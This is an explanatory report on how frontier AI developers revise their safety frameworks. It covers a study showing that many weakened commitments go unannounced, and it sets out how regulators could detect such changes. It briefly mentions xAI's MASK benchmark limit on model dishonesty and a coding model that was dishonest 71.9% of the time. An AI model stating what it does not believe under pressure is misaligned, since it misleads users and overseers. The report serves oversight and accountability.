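xAI changed its commitments on external red-teaming and its limit on dishonesty. Under the August 2025 version of its framework, xAI would deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will state something it does not believe under pressure. xAI later replaced this threshold and has not explained why. The threshold was one of the few numbers in any framework that an outsider could check by running the test. There could be good reasons for replacing it, since half is a lenient limit and developers can train a model to do well on a single public benchmark.

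xAI gave no reason for its revisions, so nobody can assess them the way GovAI assessed Anthropic's. GovAI could weigh Anthropic's collective action argument, accept part of it and change its mind. Readers of xAI's framework can only compare the two versions and guess whether the company learned something, copied a lawyer's edits or wanted more freedom.

xAI's December 2025 revision, issued just before SB 53 took effect, strengthened three commitments, added five and weakened one. Its first revision under the new law, in June 2026, weakened, removed or relocated 24 commitments, strengthened ten and added ten. With 44 material changes, it is hard to doubt that the June revision was a material modification. If it was, and if the document is xAI's framework for the purposes of SB 53, the company had 30 days to publish a justification.

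### What the four companies have in common

The counts below come from Zhu. They leave out revisions with fewer than ten material changes and versions 2.1, 2.2 and 3.2 to 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which Zhu did not trace.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
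| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

All the companies except Meta loosened existing commitments much more often than they tightened them. Many of the commitments they dropped were precise. Anthropic gave up its sixfold margin and xAI its limit on dishonesty, just as Google DeepMind gave up its "2x". These numbers were probably poor ones, chosen before anyone knew how to measure what they referred to. But replacing a poor number with a word like "sufficient" or "adequate" makes it harder to show that a company has broken its promise.

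Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also moved in a similar direction on their most important question, when they must delay a dangerous model. All three began with a rule that sounded like a prohibition but contained some exception, then rewrote it to make the exception the normal procedure. The new wording could be called an honest account of how the rules had always worked. It also means that the public had been relying on the prohibitions to be stricter than they were, and the companies benefited from that reliance while it lasted.

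Anthropic's decision to drop the pause is the best-known of these weakenings and was one of the most openly announced. The company published a long explanation, which allowed people to criticize the decision. Meta likewise stated its new release rule in its changelog. But Zhu found that Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 did not mention that the company had also removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than the baseline. Such a list helps a company notice new dangers early, yet removing the commitment drew none of the criticism that dropping the pause did.

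Anthropic lost some people's trust over a change that it explained at length. If a company explains nothing, its critics have to find the changes themselves, and they may not look. This gives developers an unfortunate incentive to explain less. It also makes public criticism a poor guide to which frameworks have weakened most, because the criticism depends so much on what developers choose to announce.

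## How much change goes unannounced

Critics mostly respond to what developers announce, so their criticism doesn't show how much changes without an announcement. Measuring unannounced changes requires comparing versions line by line, but until 2026 most researchers who studied frameworks graded only one version of each.

The most thorough of these assessments, by Stelling and colleagues, uses 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the whole process. A framework could score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and firm commitments scored higher than discretionary ones. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked that the scores were consistent across companies. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

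A score like this cannot show whether a framework is getting better or worse, since a framework at 20% may have risen from 10% or fallen from 30%. For example, no company scored above 10% for committing to look for previously unknown kinds of risk. Most had apparently never made such a commitment, but OpenAI had promised a "dedicated workstream" for identifying new categories of risk as they emerged in its 2023 beta, and the low scores don't show this difference.

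Scoring every version would help only partly. A company could gain points by appointing a risk officer and lose as many by dropping a test, leaving its total unchanged. Scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

Stelling and colleagues compared versions of the Google DeepMind and xAI frameworks, both of which were revised during the study. xAI's February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber ability, and in August it published a final version without the thresholds. xAI published no changelog, so outsiders could only guess whether it had dropped the thresholds because it had learned they were wrong or because Grok 4 had exceeded them.

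The Midas Project, a nonprofit, has collected cases like this on a public tracker called Watchtower. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a pattern of commitments giving way when they conflict with releasing a model. Some of her cases involve no revision, so comparing versions would not reveal them. For example, a week after xAI adopted its 50% limit on dishonesty, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. A collection of cases also doesn't show how common they are, because nobody has counted the changes that companies announced properly.

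### Tracing 710 commitments

Zhu's collection contains 43 framework versions, along with each developer's own account of what it had changed. Nine of the 43 come from a company replacing a file without changing its version number. Most of these replacements only fixed typos or links, but Meta used them to make two material changes to version 1.1 of its framework. One narrowed the scope from models that match or exceed the current frontier to only those that exceed it.

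Seven developers had published at least two numbered or dated versions of their safety frameworks. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, including commitments that appeared only in the newer version. For each material change (one that alters what a commitment requires), Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

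A change counts as announced if the developer's account of the revision names the commitment, or a specific group of commitments that includes it, and states the direction of the change. The account doesn't have to quote the commitment. A change is partly announced if the account identifies the commitment or its group but not the direction. For example, a reader of Microsoft's note about "adjusting the update cadence" would learn that the review schedule had changed, but not that reviews had become half as frequent. A change is silent if the account doesn't identify even the group. News reports and employees' personal posts don't count as part of the account.

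Zhu calculates two silent revision rates from these counts:

- Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

The strict rate measures how often the account is not enough on its own, and the lenient rate measures how often it wouldn't even point a reader to the right part of the document.

### One revision worked through

Zhu found that OpenAI had announced 18 of the 42 material changes in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, partly announced 14 and left 10 unannounced. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is therefore 24 ÷ 42, or 57%. The lenient rate, which doesn't, is 10 ÷ 42, or 24%.

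The announced changes include the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards after a rival's release. One unannounced change is a footnote under which models that OpenAI fine-tunes or distils from a less dangerous model will not ordinarily need additional safety measures. At least one reader found this change without the changelog. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, objected that the company no longer had to test fine-tuned models. He accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall to see the framework updated. Most changelog readers lack his expert knowledge and his reason to look.

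OpenAI introduced its list with "Key changes include", so it did not claim the list was complete. Zhu calls a change silent if a reader of the account would miss it, even if the account is accurate.

Zhu gives a 95% interval of 42% to 71% for OpenAI's strict rate and 13% to 39% for its lenient rate. These intervals describe uncertainty about the process that produced the revision, not sampling error as in an opinion poll, because Zhu counted every material change. If OpenAI's way of writing changelogs leaves each change unannounced with some fixed probability, 42 changes are too few to estimate that probability precisely, and anything from 42% to 71% would be reasonably consistent with the strict count. The calculation assumes that Zhu coded the changes correctly and that they are independent, although one vague sentence in a changelog can leave several of them partly announced. The framework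 rewrite that OpenAI promised in August 2026 will eventually provide a second revision to compare.

### The results

Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account. The other four are all xAI's.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
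| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The companies announced roughly a third of their material changes, partly announced another third and did not announce the rest. The intervals for the combined unannounced rates are 59% to 69% on the strict count and 26% to 35% on the lenient count.

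These totals leave out xAI because it publishes no account of its changes to check. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. The totals also leave out five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Zhu gives those revisions a rate of zero, so including them would lower the overall rates.

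Whether a company wrote an itemised list or a prose narrative made little difference. The strict rate was 61% for lists and 70% for narratives. Zhu tested this gap by considering all 56 ways of labelling three of the eight revisions as narratives, and 13% of them produced a gap at least as large, so the difference could easily be chance. Length did not help much either. Anthropic explained version 3.0 in more than 14,000 words and left 67% of its changes unannounced under the strict reading, while Google DeepMind explained version 3.1 in 358 words and left 48% unannounced.

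Zhu suggests that the number of separate items in a company's account matters more, because the rate tends to be lower when a company lists more of them. The evidence for this is thin. The correlation across eight revisions is −0.58, but it almost disappears (−0.13) when the number of items is divided by the number of changes. Zhu contrasts Microsoft, which had six items and a rate of 86%, with OpenAI, which had twelve items and a rate of 57%. But OpenAI also had twice as many changes to report, so both companies published one item for every three and a half changes.

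A redline makes a clearer difference to what readers learn. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, its redline marked all five material changes. A reader of only the company's two prose accounts would have missed two of them under the strict reading. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* had described a similar gap after the release of Claude Opus 4. The main version history on Anthropic's website did not explicitly mention that the company had dropped its promise to define the next safety level in advance, although a redline linked from the same page covered the change.

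The rate of unannounced change also did not fall after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it. This is weak evidence about the law, because the two groups contain different companies and Anthropic regards its Responsible Scaling Policy as outside SB 53. Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later group. Of the two companies in both groups, Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67% and Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

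### Whether companies hide weakenings

Of the 306 changes to existing commitments in all twelve pairs, 230, or 75%, weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Companies also added 173 commitments, and if these count as improvements, weakenings make up 48% of all material changes. The 48% describes the content of a typical revision, while the 75% describes only what tends to happen to commitments a company has already made. Existing commitments may also have more room to weaken than to strengthen, since one that already uses "will" is at the top of Zhu's scale of strength.

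More seriously, companies announced weakenings less often than strengthenings. Under the strict reading, 130 of 187 weakenings (70%) went unannounced, compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%). The odds of a change going unannounced were about twice as high for a weakening as for a strengthening, and by a standard test, a gap this large would arise by chance 2.2% of the time. Additions fell in between, with 62% unannounced.

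Under the lenient reading, though, the difference nearly disappears. Companies completely left out 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. The odds ratio falls to 1.15, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 74% of the time (p = 0.74). Companies were about as likely to mention the subject of a weakening as the subject of a strengthening, but less likely to say which way it had moved. They made the direction clear for 45% of the weakenings they mentioned, compared with 68% of the strengthenings.

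Even this narrower finding depends heavily on one company. Under the strict reading, Google DeepMind left all 23 of its weakenings unannounced, but only 6 of its 17 strengthenings. Without DeepMind, 65% of weakenings and 59% of strengthenings went unannounced. With only 37 strengthenings left, that six-point gap could easily be chance.

The standard test also assumes the changes are unrelated, but they cluster within eight revisions, each with its own authors and its own account of the changes. A fairer check is to count the revisions that show the pattern. Seven of the eight do, which is suggestive, but a split at least that lopsided would occur about 7% of the time if each revision were equally likely to go either way. Some of the seven are also weak evidence. In Anthropic's move to version 3.0, 77% of weakenings and 75% of strengthenings were silent, and there were only four strengthenings.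 OpenAI's revision had only two strengthenings.

It is fairly well established that companies leave many weakenings unannounced. They plausibly also announce weakenings less reliably than other changes, but this is much less certain.

### How far to trust the coding

The rates depend on how finely Zhu divides a framework into commitments. Suppose a company loosens five rules in its section on testing and announces one of them. Four of the five changes are silent if each commitment is counted separately, but nothing is silent if the section is counted as a whole, because the company has announced that its testing rules changed. When Zhu recounted all eight revisions by section, the strict rate fell from 64% to 49% and the lenient rate from 30% to 20%. Under a compromise rule, in which a section is silent if more than half of its changes are, the strict rate was 58%. The finer count seems right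 for someone who relies on one particular commitment, and the coarser one for someone who wants to know which parts to reread.

Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's models, helped with the first pass of coding, following a written codebook, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually. As a check, the same model repeated all the coding three times without seeing the earlier codes. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The repeats agreed closely with one another about which changes were material (at least 0.92), but less well about whether a company had announced them (0.76 to 0.80 where all three answers were possible).

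They also disagreed with Zhu's own codes, mainly because they used "partly announced" far more often. Zhu went back over 249 disputed rows, had fresh copies of the model code them again, and moved 84 changes from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, because it counts both categories as silent, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The lenient rate deserves much less confidence than its interval of 26% to 35% implies, because it dropped by almost half when the same documents were reread.

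The strict rate has its own weakness, because it depends on the line between announced and partly announced. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty rows. Their agreement with Zhu about announcements was about 0.6, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff recommends as a minimum for even tentative conclusions, and most of the disagreements were about that line. Their strict rates for the sample were still similar, at 52% and 55% compared with Zhu's 58%.

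Zhu wrote the codebook and settled the disputes, and no other human coded any of the material independently. The independent coders were all Claude models, which are made by Anthropic, and Anthropic made 165 of the 392 changes in the main results. There is no obvious sign that the models favoured their maker. Anthropic's combined strict rate is 62%, close to the 66% for the other developers, and Zhu's final codes count the weakening of its pause commitment in version 2.0 as silent. Still, models from one family may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated coders would be. Zhu has published the documents, the codebook and every code, so people or another company's models could repeat the work.

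Even a perfectly reliable rate of unannounced changes would be hard to judge, because nobody has calculated one for any other industry. Zhu's closest precedent for the method is a study of more than a million website privacy policies, which tracked how the texts changed but did not compare the changes with the companies' own accounts of them. Any changelog leaves things out because it is a summary, and perhaps banks and drug companies also leave two-thirds of their policy changes unannounced.

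### Two explanations

Zhu considers two reasons why the accounts might be incomplete. The first comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. In a specialised organisation, each person sees only part of the work, and nobody sees what all the small departures add up to. By the same reasoning, the people who write a framework's changelog describe the changes they intended to make. They may record that they made the security rules less prescriptive without noticing that a particular audit was dropped in the process.

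The second explanation is selective display. Sociologists have long argued that organisations keep the formal structure they show to outsiders somewhat separate from what they actually do. A company that wants its framework to reassure people will describe what it has added and say less about what it has loosened. This doesn't require deliberate deception, because its staff may simply be proud of the new parts.

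Both explanations predict incomplete accounts, but they differ on which changes will be missing. Specialisation should lead companies to overlook improvements about as often as weakenings, whereas selective display should make weakenings harder to find. Zhu thinks that specialisation explains why companies so often describe changes only as a group, and that selective display explains why they announce fewer weakenings.

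The second pattern appears only in the strict reading, so there is less for selective display to explain than Zhu's headline figures suggest. Companies entirely omitted weakenings and strengthenings at almost the same rate, as specialisation predicts. The difference is in how they described the changes they did mention, which may partly reflect their perspective. Someone who tightens a rule will naturally call it stricter, while someone who loosens a rule they thought was badly written may sincerely call it clearer. Google DeepMind wrote that it had "sharpened" its thresholds, and its staff may have believed that.

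The kinds of change that companies didn't announce also fit specialisation slightly better than deliberate hiding. Under the strict reading, 78% of changes to governance were silent, compared with 53% of changes to what a company must do when a model fails a test. A company hiding its most embarrassing changes would probably have hidden more of the second kind. These figures are only weak evidence, because they combine weakenings with improvements and Zhu draws no conclusions from the differences between categories.

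Published documents probably cannot settle the question. The best evidence would be the drafts of a changelog, which would show whether its writers had a complete list of the changes and, if so, which ones they cut.

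## How a regulator can find a weakening

A regulator does not need a company's drafts to find a weakening. The published versions of a framework show what changed, and comparing them takes patience more than legal powers. The work has eight steps, and the first six broadly follow Zhu's method:

1. Save every published file with a cryptographic hash.
2. Compare the old and new texts mechanically.
3. Trace each commitment from the old version to the new one.
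4. Decide whether each changed commitment became stronger, weaker or both.
5. Check each change against the developer's own account.
6. Look for missing commitments in companion documents.
7. Compare the framework with the developer's reports on its models.
8. Compare the dates of revisions with the dates of model releases.

### Saving the files

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, so a regulator that stores the hash of every file can tell when a developer has replaced one. Zhu kept each framework with its hash, a plain-text copy and a note of its origin, and retrieved fourteen of the files from the Internet Archive.

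A regulator cannot find every weakening by checking version numbers alone. When Meta (2025) first published version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, it covered models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. By the end of March, Meta had posted a different file under the same version number, without the words "match or", so the framework no longer covered a new model that only equalled the best existing ones.

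Zhu found a second material change in the same file. Meta had promised not to release a model that gave significant help towards "a catastrophic outcome", and it replaced that phrase with "a threat scenario". This probably made the rule stricter, because Meta defines a threat scenario as one essential part of the path to a catastrophe, and a model could help with that part without making the catastrophe possible.

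Developers replaced eight other files in the same way without changing anything material. Google DeepMind, for example, corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, and Microsoft repaired some broken text. A hash check flags these edits just as it flags Meta's. Automatic monitoring of web pages produces even more false alarms. In July 2026, ConductAtlas' *Meta Frontier AI Framework* (2026), a record kept by a commercial tracking service, logged a change to Meta's framework page. Meta had replaced a news link about WhatsApp usernames with one about a data centre in Louisiana.

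Saved copies also let a regulator compare versions after a developer removes the old ones. Anthropic issued four versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it designates for SB 53, between December 2025 and July 2026. Zhu could retrieve only the latest because Anthropic had removed the other three from the portal that hosted them. According to the changelog, the March version revised the risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models". Without the December text, outsiders can't check whether the tiers became stricter or looser.

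Anthropic may have replaced an old file with a new one, as many companies do with legal documents. SB 53 requires it to publish the modified framework but not to keep the previous one online. Anthropic keeps every version of its voluntary policy on its website, so the public can check how that policy has changed, but can't do the same for the compliance framework, which binds the company. A regulator that had downloaded the compliance framework each time it changed would have all four versions.

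### Comparing the texts

Software can mark every difference between two texts in seconds. Anthropic's redline from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy marked 15 passages. Zhu classed six as editorial, including the new date and two one-word insertions. In the other nine, Anthropic made five material changes, weakening four commitments and adding one. The redline narrowed the review to a few passages, but someone still had to work out what the changes meant.

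A mechanical comparison is much less useful when a company rewrites the whole document, as Anthropic did for version 3.0. Most of the old text would appear as deleted and most of the new text as added. The regulator then has to look for a counterpart to each old commitment, which is how Zhu found that Anthropic had dropped its list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

A regulator who compares only the sentences that state a developer's commitments can miss a change in a definition. Several of Anthropic's duties, including its duties to delay and its duty to get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report, apply only to "highly capable" models. In version 3.0, Anthropic counted a model as highly capable if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (Anthropic, 2026) instead compares progress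 with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If research would now move faster than in 2018 to 2024 even without that help, the new threshold is harder to reach. Anthropic changed when these duties apply without editing the sentences that state them, so a regulator should treat a defined term as part of every commitment that uses it.

Tracing commitments also misses changes to factual statements that readers may rely on. In August 2025, within two days of publishing its framework, xAI deleted "AISI" from a list of organisations it had worked with to identify topics for its biological weapons filter. Governments use the abbreviation for their AI safety or security institutes. Zhu did not count the deletion as material, but it could matter to a reader who had taken the list as a sign of government involvement.

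Even with both texts side by side, it can be hard to tell whether a change strengthens or weakens a framework. Anthropic did not say which way two of the five changes in version 3.1 went. One of them replaced the version 3.0 commitment that "Separate internal reviewers will provide comprehensive feedback" on draft Risk Reports with a commitment that Anthropic "will solicit comprehensive internal feedback". The feedback no longer has to come from separate reviewers, so the commitment is weaker, although the company may still ask the same people.

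The other change affects which internal models a Risk Report must cover. Version 3.0 covered an internal model if it posed significant risks beyond those of Anthropic's public models. Version 3.1 covers one if it poses significant risks beyond those of models in a prior Risk Report. Both versions always cover internal models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic has already reported on a dangerous internal model and then builds another that is just as dangerous, only the old rule could require a report on the new model. But only the new rule could cover an internal model that is as dangerous as a public model Anthropic has released since its last report. A regulator should record a change like this as mixed and ask the company which situation it expects.

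A regulator can compare the changes with the developer's account of them to decide what else to ask about. On its website, Anthropic described "two minor updates" and some smaller edits for style and clarity. In the policy's changelog, it also mentioned internal feedback. It didn't mention the new comparison for internal models in either place. This check finds only omissions, so it won't find a large weakening that a company has announced in full.

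### Following commitments into other documents

When a commitment disappears from a safety framework, the regulator should search the developer's companion documents before concluding that the commitment is gone. It should search by subject, because companies often rewrite a commitment when they move it. Zhu found eight relocated commitments in revisions that came with an account of the changes. Under the strict reading, the developers had not announced six of those moves.

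OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework thirteen months after version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. Even if a commitment that OpenAI dropped from the older document reappeared in the newer one, it would have been missing for more than a year. Zhu therefore did not use the newer document to decide what had happened to commitments in version 2.

A regulator should also record what a companion document lacks. Gallagher calls Anthropic's compliance framework "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy and argues that it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. Zhu found that some security commitments moved to the compliance framework, which makes the contrast less stark but doesn't address Gallagher's point about the tiers.

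### Comparing the text with what developers do

A company can loosen a framework by interpreting it more leniently, without changing its text. Gallagher gives the example of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI classed as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the framework was ambiguous and required safeguards against misaligned behaviour only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI had no robust way to measure. Outside critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the text was not ambiguous.

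A regulator who only compared versions of the framework would have found nothing here. If OpenAI later rewrote the sentence to match its own reading, the change might even look like a clarification. A regulator can notice the problem only by comparing the model's safety report, often called a system card, with the framework in force at the time.

Google's case depended on which model it had tested. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google replied that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that its existing evaluations applied, then added that it had run further tests and found the mode safe to release. About a week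 after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. That is plausible but unproven, and a regulator with the power to demand an answer could settle it quickly.

Anthropic's Risk Reports make part of this comparison easier, because the company's policy requires each report to discuss noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the previous one. But, as GovAI points out, these reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to say about itself.

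The last step is to compare dates, which helps a regulator pick out changes to examine more closely. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. The timing could mean that Anthropic changed a rule it was about to miss, but it may have had less reason to weaken the standard, because it said it had not established that the model needed ASL-3 and was applying it as a precaution.

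Publication dates don't show when staff proposed a change or what they knew about the model by then, so a regulator would also need the internal dates of the first draft, the test results and the release decision. When a company often revises its framework and releases models, some revisions will fall close to a release by chance. Anthropic, for example, published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

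### Four ways to disclose a revision

Developers could save regulators much of this work. California requires developers to justify material modifications, and the EU Code requires a changelog stating how and why the framework changed. Anthropic has often published redlines voluntarily. Zhu proposes also requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

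Anthropic's change to internal feedback shows how much these forms of disclosure differ. The table quotes the company where it published any wording. The last row gives an example of what Zhu's proposal would add.

| Form of disclosure | What a reader learns about the change |
|---|---|
| Justification | Anthropic considers the revision "mostly clarificatory" |
| Changelog | The revision addresses "how we use internal feedback on Risk Reports" |
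| Redline | The old and new wording |
| List with directions | Feedback no longer has to come from separate internal reviewers (weakened) |

The best argument for the list of material changes is that outsiders can prove it wrong. If a company lists four changes and a regulator finds five, the company has clearly left one out. It is harder to refute a company that says only that it clarified its approach to feedback. A company that knowingly labelled a weakening as a strengthening might also break SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

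A redline is more complete than a list of changes and takes less work, because software can produce it. But readers must work out which edits matter, and a redline is least useful for a full rewrite. Anthropic has published five redlines but none for version 3.0, its largest revision, where a list would have helped most. Zhu argues that a redline alone would satisfy the proposed duty, though Anthropic's redline left readers to work out whether two changes strengthened or weakened the framework. Requiring both documents would be better, because readers could use the redline to check the list.

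Companies might treat the list as a formality and describe each loss in bland terms. A regulator could limit this by requiring the old and new wording beside each entry and tracing a sample of commitments itself. The list would leave out trivial edits, such as corrected commas and updated links. Anthropic's version 3.0 had 86 material changes, the most in Zhu's study. At forty words each, listing them would take about 3,400 words, roughly a quarter of the length of the company's explanation of that revision.

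The objection that developers would write more vaguely is harder to answer. A company that must publicly list every promise it loosens has another reason to avoid making precise ones. The list would at least show when a company replaced a number with a word like "adequate". It would not help with a framework that was vague from the start, so it works better alongside rules on what a framework must contain, such as those in the EU Code.

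Companies might also put off useful revisions, such as dropping an obsolete test, to avoid labeling anything "weakened". Regulators could reduce this pressure by letting companies give a reason beside each entry and by treating the label as a description of the text, without presuming that the company did something wrong.

### The nuclear rule

US nuclear regulation goes further than requiring disclosure. Under 10 CFR 50.54, which sets conditions on reactor licences, an operator must get approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before changing certain plans in a way that lowers their standard. It may make other changes to those plans without approval.

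An operator may change its quality assurance programme, which sets out how it checks safety-related work, without the NRC's prior approval "provided the change does not reduce the commitments" in the programme description that the NRC accepted. A change to an emergency plan counts as reducing the plan's effectiveness if it reduces the operator's ability to perform an emergency planning function, which the NRC defines as a capability or resource needed to prepare for and respond to a radiological emergency. In its guidance, the NRC (2009) set out a method for evaluating proposed changes to emergency plans and told operators to submit those that reduce effectiveness as applications to amend their licences.

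Suppose an emergency plan keeps someone on every shift who can estimate how much radiation would reach people downwind. The operator wants to rely instead on a specialist who can arrive within an hour. The plan would still assign the task to a qualified person, but the plant could not do it until the specialist arrived. The operator would need approval unless someone else on the shift could do the work. It would not need approval if it only changed the specialist's job title.

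The difference between the two tests resembles the difference between weakening a framework's text and making the public less safe. A commitments test is easier to apply because an official can compare the documents, but it also catches harmless changes. In 1995 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned the commission to let operators change more of their quality assurance programmes without approval (NRC 1999). The regulation now lists several changes that do not count as reductions, such as replacing specific job titles with generic ones that still make the function clear. By that standard, Google DeepMind's "appropriate governance function" would probably be too vague to replace its named councils.

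An effectiveness test allows more flexibility but requires more judgement. NRC's *Transformative Change to 10 CFR 50.54(q)* proposes dropping the test for emergency plans. Operators could make any change without prior approval, but would have to report each one within 30 days with a summary of their analysis and keep the paperwork for inspectors. The rule would then be similar to California's, but with better records.

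AI safety frameworks lack the accepted baseline that both tests need. The NRC accepts an operator's quality assurance programme before it asks whether a change reduces the commitments in it. No regulator has accepted an AI developer's framework as adequate in this way. California could use the last published version as the baseline, but that would be unfair, because a developer with an ambitious framework would need permission to relax it slightly while a competitor could keep a weak one. Every company would also have an incentive to promise as little as possible in its first version.

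An effectiveness test would run into a similar problem, because SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must address but doesn't specify how well the developer must perform on each. Nuclear regulations define what an emergency plan must be able to do, so an official can check whether a plant can still do it. The EU Code comes closer to this than SB 53 does, because it requires certain contents and calls for frameworks to be at least state of the art. California's proposed baseline standards could eventually supply the performance requirements that SB 53 lacks.

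Until then, a regulator could treat strengthening and weakening changes differently, as the nuclear rule does, without adopting its full approval process. Developers could strengthen commitments immediately but would have to give notice before weakening one, so that outsiders could object while the old text was still in force. The notice period would have to be short, because AI developers revise their frameworks much more often than a nuclear operator should need to rewrite an emergency plan. Changes that strengthen some commitments and weaken others would need the same notice as weakenings, because companies would otherwise add a small improvement to every weakening to avoid giving notice.

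### Who watches now

The Midas Project's Watchtower is the most visible monitor. It logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, and compares the policies with what the companies release. Its staff can question a company, as they did with Google, but cannot make it answer. They work from public documents, so they cannot see redacted text. Zhu notes that Watchtower does not define a measure of unannounced change or test how consistently its staff judge it, so a regulator could use it to find leads but not to estimate how common unannounced changes are.

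METR compares frameworks across companies, and companies sometimes invite it to see much more than they publish. For its review of Anthropic's Risk Report, it had figures from the unredacted version. Under version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic lets an outside reviewer see everything except what it must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer must not disclose confidential details but may publish criticism, including an opinion on whether the public redactions hide anything important.

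Anthropic must commission such a review only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and its redactions prevent outsiders from judging its conclusions. The company's executives, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether the redactions do so. These reviews concern the Risk Reports, so a reviewer might discover a weakened practice but has no particular duty to look for changes in the policy.

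The EU AI Office is the public body best placed to find a weakening, because companies that sign the EU Code send it their full frameworks and changelogs, including passages the public never sees. Zhu points out that the office already has what it needs to calculate a silent revision rate for every signatory. But that rate would only measure how well companies explain their changes to regulators, since the Code does not require them to give the public the same explanation.

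California's agencies start with less information. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to send it their frameworks or justifications. State officials have to find those online, as the public does, and would have to build their own archive. Developers must keep unredacted text for five years, which could help the attorney general in an investigation, but someone would first have to suspect that a redacted passage had changed.

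Employees can see whether a softened promise led staff to do less, which outsiders can't. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation if they report a violation of the act or a specific, substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. An employee who found that the company had changed the framework the act requires without publishing a justification could report a violation. Protection is less certain for an employee who only thinks a properly published change was a mistake.

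Anthropic's staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and at least one recipient must be an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports. In March 2026 Anthropic published an expanded reporting policy that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. The Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to record differences between versions in the changelog, so an employee could in principle report an unannounced change as a breach.

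Employees can help a regulator find a weakening only if they see the relevant documents. In version 3.1 of its safety framework, Anthropic noted that staff who read the unredacted Risk Reports could object if the public version left out too much. When it later narrowed that access to at least 200 employees, it reduced the number of people who could notice a misleading redaction.

### How much of the work language models can do

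Language models can already extract commitments from a long document, match them to passages in a new version, and draft an explanation of each change. They can repeat this work whenever a company updates a file. Zhu found that they are less consistent when they judge whether a company has announced a change.

A regulator should check the models' quotations mechanically, because a made-up quotation could lead to a false accusation. Zhu verified all the quoted passages against the saved documents in 2,130 checks. These checks show that the quoted words appear in the documents, but not that the model understood them.

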